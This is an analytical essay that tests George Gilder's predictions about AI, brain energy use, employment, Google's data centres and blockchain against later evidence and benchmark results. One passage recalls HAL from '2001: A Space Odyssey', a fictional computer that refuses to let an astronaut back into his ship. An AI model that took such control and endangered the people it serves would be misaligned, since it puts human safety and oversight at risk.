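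Gilder liked to compare the energy that brains and machines use. He said on Fox News that when "big blue" beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, Kasparov was using 12 to 14 watts and the machine was effectively using gigawatts. He told Robinson that it was connected to big cloud data centres. The machine was Deep Blue ("Big Blue" is a nickname for IBM), and it won in 1997, nine years before Gilder's own date for the start of the cloud era. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power lots of it*, repeats an estimate by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University that Deep Blue used 15 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is more than 60,000 times that.

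*Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) puts the brain's power use nearer 20 watts, which means Deep Blue used about 750 times as much power as Kasparov's brain. That gap is still large, but in chess it did not last. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. A phone uses only a few watts, so if lower energy use were a sign of real thought, there would be stronger evidence of thought in the phone than in its opponents.

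Gilder also compared the connectome, the complete map of the connections in a brain, with a map of the internet. In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* he says that a connectome would take about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), and that a map of all the connections in the internet took about the same. His figure is reasonable for microscope images of a brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex whose images filled more than 2 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁵ bytes). A human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so images at that resolution would fill about 2.4 zettabytes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives 205.7 exabytes, about a fifth of a zettabyte, for images at a coarser resolution.

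But images of the wiring take up far more space than a map of it. *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology* (Dipietro, Gonzalez-Mego and colleagues, 2023) describes a project on part of a fruit fly's brain in which over 20 terabytes of raw data became a wiring graph of 26 megabytes. By a rough calculation, a list of where every connection in a human brain leads would fill between about 0.5 and 5 petabytes, at least 200,000 times less than a zettabyte. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between them, according to *Hostages* (2026), and it takes 37 bits, or a little under 5 bytes, to identify one neuron.

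The internet's zettabyte is close to the amount of traffic the internet carried in a year around 2016, so it doesn't seem to be a map of connections either. Gilder had apparently equated the data in a set of photographs with a year of traffic, and that comparison doesn't show which network is more complex.

Brains are more efficient than artificial neural networks, which is a good reason for engineers to study them. Companies train the largest networks on around 10¹³ words or word fragments, using megawatts of power for months, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, as *Hostages* estimates. But the energy a machine uses doesn't show whether it can find an answer. It is also hard to compare how much energy a brain and a machine use for a single task. According to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, concentrating hard raises the brain's local consumption by less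 than 10 percent, and a brain in a coma still uses half its normal power.

### The "Indian summer"

On 5 November 2020 Marks asked Gilder why he believed AI was on the verge of an "Indian summer", a warm spell before winter. An AI winter is a period when progress stalls and funding dries up, as had happened more than once since the 1960s. Gilder accepted the phrase and said that the dream of machines that design ever better machines was "all going to come a cropper". Mind Matters calls "Indian summer" Gilder's term, but in the published extract it comes from Marks's question.

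Marks then said that people were talking less about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. Gilder replied that this was because AI is "application specific", and that all computers ultimately are. His claim about computers is strange from an admirer of Turing, whose 1936 paper described a universal machine that could run any program, as Gilder had explained to Robinson two years earlier.

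The first claim was mostly fair as a description of AI in 2020. Systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold were each built for one task, playing Go and predicting protein structures. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 that summer, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. Its successors could do a much wider range of tasks. Gilder gave no date for the AI winter he predicted, so one could still come, but the field grew faster than ever in the six years after his forecast.

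*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests how general these systems have become. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the paper met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). It still fell short on nearly three projects in five, so it is not a general substitute for a good freelancer. But the projects come from many different trades, and a program confined to one application could not have done nearly as well.

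### Jobs

Gilder told Levin that the fear of AI destroying jobs everywhere was "nonsense". He reasoned that companies employ people because they are productive, so machines that make people more productive also make them more employable. He expected AI to increase employment, as he thought all earlier machines had, and to make jobs better, safer and more exciting. He also thought AI was a smaller change than the move from farms to factories.

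This reasoning leaves out demand. If a machine lets 50 people do the work of 100, their employer needs all 100 only if it can sell twice as much. Sometimes it can, because lower costs lead to lower prices and more customers. Otherwise some workers have to find jobs elsewhere. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900 and under 2 percent a century later, yet total employment grew greatly. Gilder's view fits that history for the economy as a whole, but not for a farmhand who had to leave farming. He also assumed the machine would help a worker, but an AI agent that completes a whole project may replace the worker.

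Recent evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the decline there had another cause.

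So far, Gilder has been right that AI would not destroy jobs everywhere. But if AI caused even part of the American gap, he was wrong that all such machines make people more employable. Most of this evidence comes from a period when AI agents could do very little paid work by themselves.

### Google, data centres and blockchains

Gilder's forecasts about Google have fared worst. In the Hoover Institution interview, Robinson summarised part of the argument of *Life After Google*, that bigger data centres were bringing only small improvements and were getting hard to power and cool. Gilder compared the centres to aluminium plants, because companies build both beside large bodies of water. When Robinson suggested that blockchains might make Google's centres irrelevant, Gilder said the centres would be like the big abandoned aluminium plants near The Dalles in Oregon, where Google has one of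 its largest sites.

Power did become a serious constraint. American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than 4 percent of the national total. But companies responded by finding more power and building more centres. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

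Gilder also told Robinson that smartphone advertising was "not a viable business", because people clicked on only 0.06 percent of the ads and about half of those clicks were mistakes. Ads with a tiny response rate can still be profitable when showing another one costs almost nothing. Google's advertising revenue rose from $116 billion in 2018 to $265 billion in 2024. Alphabet was worth about $870 billion at the time of the interview, and it passed $3 trillion in September 2025.

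On Fox News in October 2018, Gilder predicted that "cryptocosmic companies" would dominate the list of the world's most valuable companies within ten years. He pointed out that Exxon, Walmart and two Chinese state companies had led the list ten years earlier, and that Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had since replaced them. His prediction has until October 2028 to come true. So far, the newcomer at the top is Nvidia, and no blockchain company is close to the top.

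Bitcoin has done much better, and all its coins together were worth more than $2 trillion for much of 2025. But Bitcoin is not a company, and Gilder had told Levin that it was too flawed in its existing form to become the basis of a new currency. In 2021 he told Raging Capital Ventures that he preferred a rival called Bitcoin SV, which he called the work of "the real Satoshi Craig Wright". The High Court in London ruled in 2024 that Wright was not Satoshi. Gilder also expected all money to be on the blockchain within a decade, a forecast that runs until 2031. Blockchains have needed giant data centres of their own, and one of the largest Bitcoin-mining sites in the United States is in Rockdale, Texas.

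Kling saw some of these problems in 2018. He wrote that if human intelligence has something that computers cannot emulate, blockchain does not supply it. He suspected that security problems came from human weaknesses and from the difficulty of locking up data without obstructing people who have good reason to use it. He had once hoped that decentralised computing would increase freedom, but he had come to think that too little regard for liberty was a human problem and not a technical one.

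Gilder thought Google put itself at risk by avoiding prices, and Kling's best objection is to this claim. Suppose a film costs $1 million to make and nothing to copy. Charging 100,000 viewers $10 each would cover the cost, but it would turn away everyone willing to pay only $3, though serving them would cost nothing. Advertising avoids this by making the film free. Kling thought subscriptions might work better than advertising. Google has since built a large subscription business alongside its advertising, and by March 2025 YouTube's music and premium services had 125 million subscribers, including trials.

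## Who challenged him, and how did his message change with the audience?

Peter Robinson was the only interviewer who argued with Gilder about AI at any length, and he did it as a friend. Gilder accepted some of what Robinson said about the harm technology had done to people, but conceded nothing about what machines could do. He told other hosts much the same stories, often in the same words. The other topics he discussed alongside AI changed a good deal, mostly because hosts asked about different things and he developed new interests after 2018.

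### Robinson's objections

Robinson first objected that Google's founders, whom Gilder had just called delusional, had built a company worth $870 billion in 20 years. "There are a lot of delusional, brilliant Marxists in the world," Gilder replied. When Robinson asked how they had done it, Gilder called it a fabulous accomplishment and said that they had dominated the era. This was a fair reply about AI, since people can build a superb search engine and still be wrong about minds. It was less convincing about business, because a high share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and Gilder didn't say why so many of them disagreed with him.

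Robinson then quoted Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state and Gilder's tutor at Harvard, who had written in *The Atlantic* that spring that AI might lead to "a world relying on machines ungoverned by ethical or philosophical norms". Gilder said that he loved Kissinger, but that Kissinger had absorbed Google's way of seeing the world and was wrong, because AI only extends human intelligence and, like any other machine, needs an oracle. This missed Kissinger's point, since he feared that people would come to rely on machines with no ethics, and a machine that cannot think fits that description. Gilder told Levin that October that machines cannot really have judgement.

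Robinson next raised HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship. He asked whether machines would just never be that smart, or whether such intelligence was impossible for them in principle. Gilder said it was impossible in principle and called computers "systems of gates, of dumb components". Robinson didn't challenge this, though he could have replied that HAL is frightening because it controls the doors, which endangers the astronaut whether or not HAL thinks.

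Gilder conceded the most when Robinson challenged him about *Life After Television*. Robinson complained that the book had not warned readers about pornography, or about children who can't put down their phones. Gilder thought he had mentioned pornography. Gerard, who admires the book's predictions, says it leaves out the bad side effects of the network it describes. Robinson also said that technology had made people passive, uncreative and lonely. Gilder answered that people had been all three before, but then said he essentially agreed about the effects. He blamed AI and the rest of the Google era, and called blockchain an "almost-perfect answer".

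In the Hoover Institution transcript, Robinson challenged Gilder's optimism about blockchain. When Gilder said he was sceptical that "this technology is the eschaton", meaning the final thing in history, Robinson assumed he was talking about blockchain. "No, AI," said Gilder. Robinson objected that in 1990 Gilder had expected computers to make life better and now he expected it of blockchain, yet people were still sinners. He cited the Catholic thinker Jacques Maritain, who held that history gets better and worse at the same time, and suggested that blockchain too might have significant costs.

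Gilder agreed that people die and that blockchain would not cure "the intrinsic torments of life and sin", but he named no drawbacks of blockchain itself. Two years later, Mind Matters pointed to one in an editorial note to its interview with him, *While the West Hesitates, China Is Moving to Blockchain* (2020), which said that Bitcoin was safer from hacking but perhaps less safe from fraud. That July, scammers had taken over the Twitter accounts of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others to swindle people out of bitcoin. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment like that, but nobody can reverse one on the Bitcoin blockchain.

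### Levin and Marks

Mark Levin asked some open questions on Fox News, such as whether the singularity was possible and whether machines could have judgement. He accepted Gilder's answers and usually drew the conclusion himself. After Gilder said that machines cannot surprise anyone, Levin replied, "So machines have masters called human beings." Later he asked, "we have really nothing to fear, do we?" When Gilder said that AI would create better jobs, Levin added that someone would have to service the machines. A more sceptical host might have asked how many such jobs there would be, and whether people who lost their old jobs could do them.

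As a computer engineer, Robert Marks was better placed than Levin to test Gilder's claims, but he took the main one for granted in his questions. He introduced superintelligence by saying that it required creativity, and added, "I think that we both agree that AI and computers can't be creative." His opening question in the first episode was whether Gilder saw AI as "a new demotion of the human race". Mind Matters prints the answer, in which Gilder compared AI to the astronomy that moved the earth from the centre of everything to the edge, an odd comparison for his purpose because the astronomers were right.

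### Kurzweil's talk at COSM

Gilder gave his most famous opponent, Ray Kurzweil, a platform at the COSM summit in October 2019, where Kurzweil spoke by video. Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil* reports that he expected computers to have common sense by 2029, and to pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's. He also expected people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. "Even the very best human is just another notch to pass," he said. The only question the report attributes to Gilder was how far away people were from collecting everything in Kurzweil's brain, which invited Kurzweil to continue, and he did.

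Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* describes the criticism from the panel that followed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned that people who extrapolate exponentials "can be exponentially wrong". He said the computers Kurzweil credited with reading 100 million sentences only retrieved words. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, disputed Kurzweil's claim that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without any information about the game, since a person had defined the program's rewards. This is close to Gilder's oracle, though a definition of winning doesn't tell a player how to win. Marks compared the singularity to the homunculus, the artificial man that alchemists hoped to make.

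According to Mind Matters, nobody on the panel defended superintelligence, so Kurzweil was its only advocate. A dissenting remark may have gone unreported, because the account is not a transcript and comes from the website of the centre that sponsored the summit. But the panellists did not all share Gilder's view. Etzioni also said, "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance." That is an objection to Kurzweil's dates, which someone could make while believing that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

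Craig Mundie came closest to supporting Kurzweil. Mind Matters reports that he expected machines to understand each patient in more detail than any doctor could follow, and that other experts at the summit were sceptical.

A year later, in the conversation that Mind Matters published, Gilder told Marks that Kurzweil was becoming "increasingly modest", because he now said that the singularity would improve people rather than displace them. This was hardly a retreat, since Kurzweil's 2005 book on the singularity already had the subtitle *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

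Gilder was willing to argue in public. For COSM 2021, he planned to debate Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, about China, and the historian Niall Ferguson about COVID, but he announced no such debate about AI.

### The *Wall Street Journal* interview

Tunku Varadarajan's interview gave Gilder his widest audience among economists. In it he attacked the "new catastrophe theory", his name for the belief that AI will make human minds obsolete (Busch School of Business, 2018). He thought this belief was creating support for a guaranteed annual income, and that such an income would make capitalist culture collapse.

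David Henderson quoted Gilder's argument that machines cannot be minds and commented on Econlib, "I'm not saying Gilder is right, but I think he's right." When a reader asked, Henderson confirmed that he meant he was fairly sure but not certain. He offered no argument of his own. He criticized only Gilder's economics, especially the proposal to cancel student loans and pay for it with money from college endowments. Henderson called taking the endowment money a "really horrible idea" because the colleges would hand it over only if the government forced them.

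The best objection about AI came from a reader who signed himself Ken P. He thought Gilder underestimated the victory at Go. He argued that the game has too many positions for a program to win by following rules that someone has written down, so it had to practise until it had something like intuition. Neither Levin nor Robinson raised this point, although it directly challenges Gilder's claim that machines only repeat what people put into them. Ken P added that he was less confident because Gilder surely knew more about information theory than he did.

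### The same story for every audience

Gilder's favourite joke about Silicon Valley was that its billionaires would leave for another planet while everyone else retired to the beach. He told it to Robinson, Levin and Marks, and at the Dallas launch. Mind Matters' *Philosopher George Gilder Talks About AI and Real Innovation* (2025) reprints the Dallas version.

| Occasion | Who leaves with Musk | Destination | Everyone else |
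|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, August 2018 | Brin and Page | "some remote planet" | Beaches and a guaranteed annual income |
| Levin, October 2018 | Brin and Page | "remote planets" | Beaches |
| Dallas, 2019 | Page, Brin, Kurzweil and other believers in the singularity | "a nearby planet" | The beach and a guaranteed annual income |
| Marks, November 2020 | "Maybe" Brin, Page and other AI entrepreneurs | "nearby planets" | Beaches and a guaranteed annual income |

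He repeated other claims in the same way. He told Robinson that Google was having a nervous breakdown because its strategy and technology contradicted themselves. In 2019, according to Mind Matters, he said the same of Google, this time citing a staff protest against AI work for the Pentagon as the symptom. He told Levin, and later Marks in almost the same words, that AI makes workers more productive and so more employable. With Marks he added one qualification, that technology never destroys jobs "at least in a free economy".

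He also held to some opinions that a conservative audience might have disliked. President Trump was complaining in 2018 that Google's search results were rigged against him. Gilder told Varadarajan that this was no time for conservatives to extend government power over search engines, and he told Robinson that he opposed attacking the big technology companies through regulation.

### What the hosts' questions changed

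Gilder's interviews with Robinson and Levin make a good comparison because he was promoting the same book in both, less than seven weeks apart. Robinson first asked why Gilder called Google neo-Marxist, and they spent most of the time on Google's business and blockchain before Robinson introduced AI as a "special topic". Levin's first words on the subject were "Capitalism versus socialism. Explain." He and Gilder went on to discuss student loans, net neutrality, climate change and Israel. Gilder's opinions were the same in both interviews, so the hosts' questions account for nearly all of the difference between them.

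Levin's question brought out a link between Gilder's economics and his view of AI that is easy to miss in the other interviews. Gilder argued on Fox that socialism fails because creative people surprise the planners, and a few minutes later that a machine cannot create because it cannot surprise anyone. His case against AI is largely his case against central planning applied to computers, which helps explain why an economic writer felt so sure of it.

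On *Mind Matters*, AI and human uniqueness became the main subject. Gilder told Marks that people who think the mind is a machine overlook where human creativity and consciousness come from, since humans were made "in the image of their Creator". He had used the phrase on Fox in 2018, about the human mind and again about Israel, and *Mind Matters* quotes it from his World News Daily interview that August. He brought up God with Robinson too, so he didn't reserve the theme for religious audiences. Marks gave him more room for it, and *Gaming AI* had made it more central to his work.

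Gilder's emphasis on privacy varied. The notes to Conservative Book Club's *Episode #24* advertise an account of how Google "ended our privacy as we know it", and he complained to Robinson that the internet required everything from passwords to "your irises, your DNA". But he told Marks that he liked facial recognition, both on his iPhone and at airports. His approval of the iPhone's system is consistent with his complaint, because the data stays on the phone. Airport systems, however, usually check faces against a central database, the arrangement he wanted blockchains to replace. He had told Robinson, though, that he cared less about privacy than about people being able to prove their innocence.

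### Bitcoin SV and the investors

Gilder's toughest questioner after Robinson was Charles Miller, who interviewed him in London in February 2020 for CoinGeek, a website and conference organiser that promotes Bitcoin SV. AI doesn't come up in the published transcript (CoinGeek, 2020). Gilder wanted money with a fixed value, as under the gold standard, and Miller objected that living standards had risen spectacularly since currencies left gold. Gilder answered that economists had vastly underestimated technological progress, and gave the falling cost of lighting as an example. That answer supports Miller's objection, because the end of the gold standard looks less harmful if people have gained even more than the statistics show.

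Miller also asked whether he was 100 percent confident that Bitcoin SV would matter to billions of people. Gilder said "Yup", but then added that he didn't know which Bitcoin it would be and that SV was not yet a complete solution. On stage with Craig Wright, he was polite but critical. According to CoinGeek's conference report (2020), he asked why Satoshi had limited the supply to 21 million coins and said that a fixed value would be better. Wright replied that someone would have to fix the value. The report's only line on AI was Gilder's usual complaint that Silicon Valley wants technology to usurp human intelligence instead of enhancing it.

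By the time William Martin interviewed him for Raging Capital Ventures in autumn 2021, Gilder no longer expressed these doubts. He favored Bitcoin SV and accepted Wright's claim to be Satoshi, which the High Court later rejected. Yet Bitcoin SV has the same limit of 21 million coins that he had called a mistake when he discussed Bitcoin with Marks. He seems to have grown more convinced. A wish to please his audience doesn't explain the change, because he had been more guarded with Bitcoin SV's own supporters 20 months earlier than he was with investors. CoinGeek reports that he told the audience at another of its conferences that his new book would mention Wright quite a bit.

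One attraction was speed. Gerard criticises *Life After Google* for describing at length how Google struggles to grow, without asking whether blockchains can. Gilder did address this in London, telling Miller that the original Bitcoin could handle only five to ten transactions a second, and that Wright had told him the night before that the new one could manage millions. However, more transactions mean more data for every computer that keeps the full record. Fewer people can then afford to run such a computer, and the system becomes more centralised, which Gilder wanted to avoid.

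Gilder also told Martin that the world was entering "life after silicon", with a new economy built on carbon materials such as graphene and nanotubes. He was answering a question an investor would naturally ask, about which technologies and companies interested him most. But the notes to his last podcast with Marks, a year earlier, also list carbon computing, so he had not saved the idea for investors. Financial Sense's *George Gilder on Life After Google*, an earlier programme for investors, was about blockchain, which suggests that the change of subject had more to do with the date than with the audience.

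### Talks without transcripts

Several of his talks survive only as recordings or short descriptions, which show the topics but not his exact arguments. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) posted a video of his speech of 12 October 2018 with a summary about Google's business model and its replacement, which the summary calls the "cryptocon". The summary does not mention AI. The Busch School conference that month has a title, "Does Human Work Still Matter in an Era of Big Government and Big Data?", but no published text. No transcript of a Fox Business interview about either book has been found, so Levin's programme is the best evidence of how Gilder presented AI on television.

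Two podcasts from 2021 again suggest that Gilder's message depended heavily on the host. The notes to The Moral Imagination focus on materialism and the mistake of treating the mind as a computer. Meeting of Minds' *George Gilder on COVID Panic, Bitcoin Design Flaws, Why AI Isn't 'I'*, recorded at the libertarian festival FreedomFest, is mostly about energy, the pandemic and currencies. Its only segment plainly about the mind, on mapping the human brain, lasts less than five minutes.

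### After 2021

Gilder had told Levin that there was nothing to fear from AI, but he later said the danger he saw in it was that people "worship it and defer to it". Mind Matters quoted the remark around the start of 2023 from an article by the journalist Vish Gain. This danger was much like the one in Kissinger's article, which Gilder had dismissed in 2018. He still said that AI could never be creative, and he still expected it to create jobs.

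In May 2025 he spoke for an hour with Wesley J. Smith, a colleague at the Discovery Institute. Humanize's *George Gilder on Artificial Intelligence, Economic Innovation, and the Promise of Cryptocurrency* has audio but no transcript. The announcement on *Mind Matters* quotes the 2019 Dallas version of the joke about Musk and the beach, which isn't evidence of Gilder's views in 2025.

In *Freedom and the Future*, his review of *How Progress Ends* by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey for the *Claremont Review of Books*, Gilder (2026) dismisses superintelligence as a fashionable prophecy and says that AI depends on human intellect to explore the world. He credits AI with skill in language as well as in logic and mathematics, which is more than he usually allowed in 2018. He does not mention blockchain, which he offered as the solution to almost every problem in the earlier interviews.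 He also changed what he meant by the "materialist superstition", which he had described to Marks in 2020 as the belief that nothing exists except matter and its laws, and now uses for the belief that resources are finite and running out.

The essay's main evidence about AI was already old when the essay appeared. Following Frey, Gilder cites ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well machines learn unfamiliar tasks. He writes that language models grew ten-thousandfold by 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, with GPT-4.0 at around 5 percent. But OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on those puzzles in December 2024, a year and a half before the essay. Later models also improved greatly on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. Gilder treated the low scores as a sign that machines lack the creativity that new skills require, so if the test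 measures that creativity, the high scores count against his argument.
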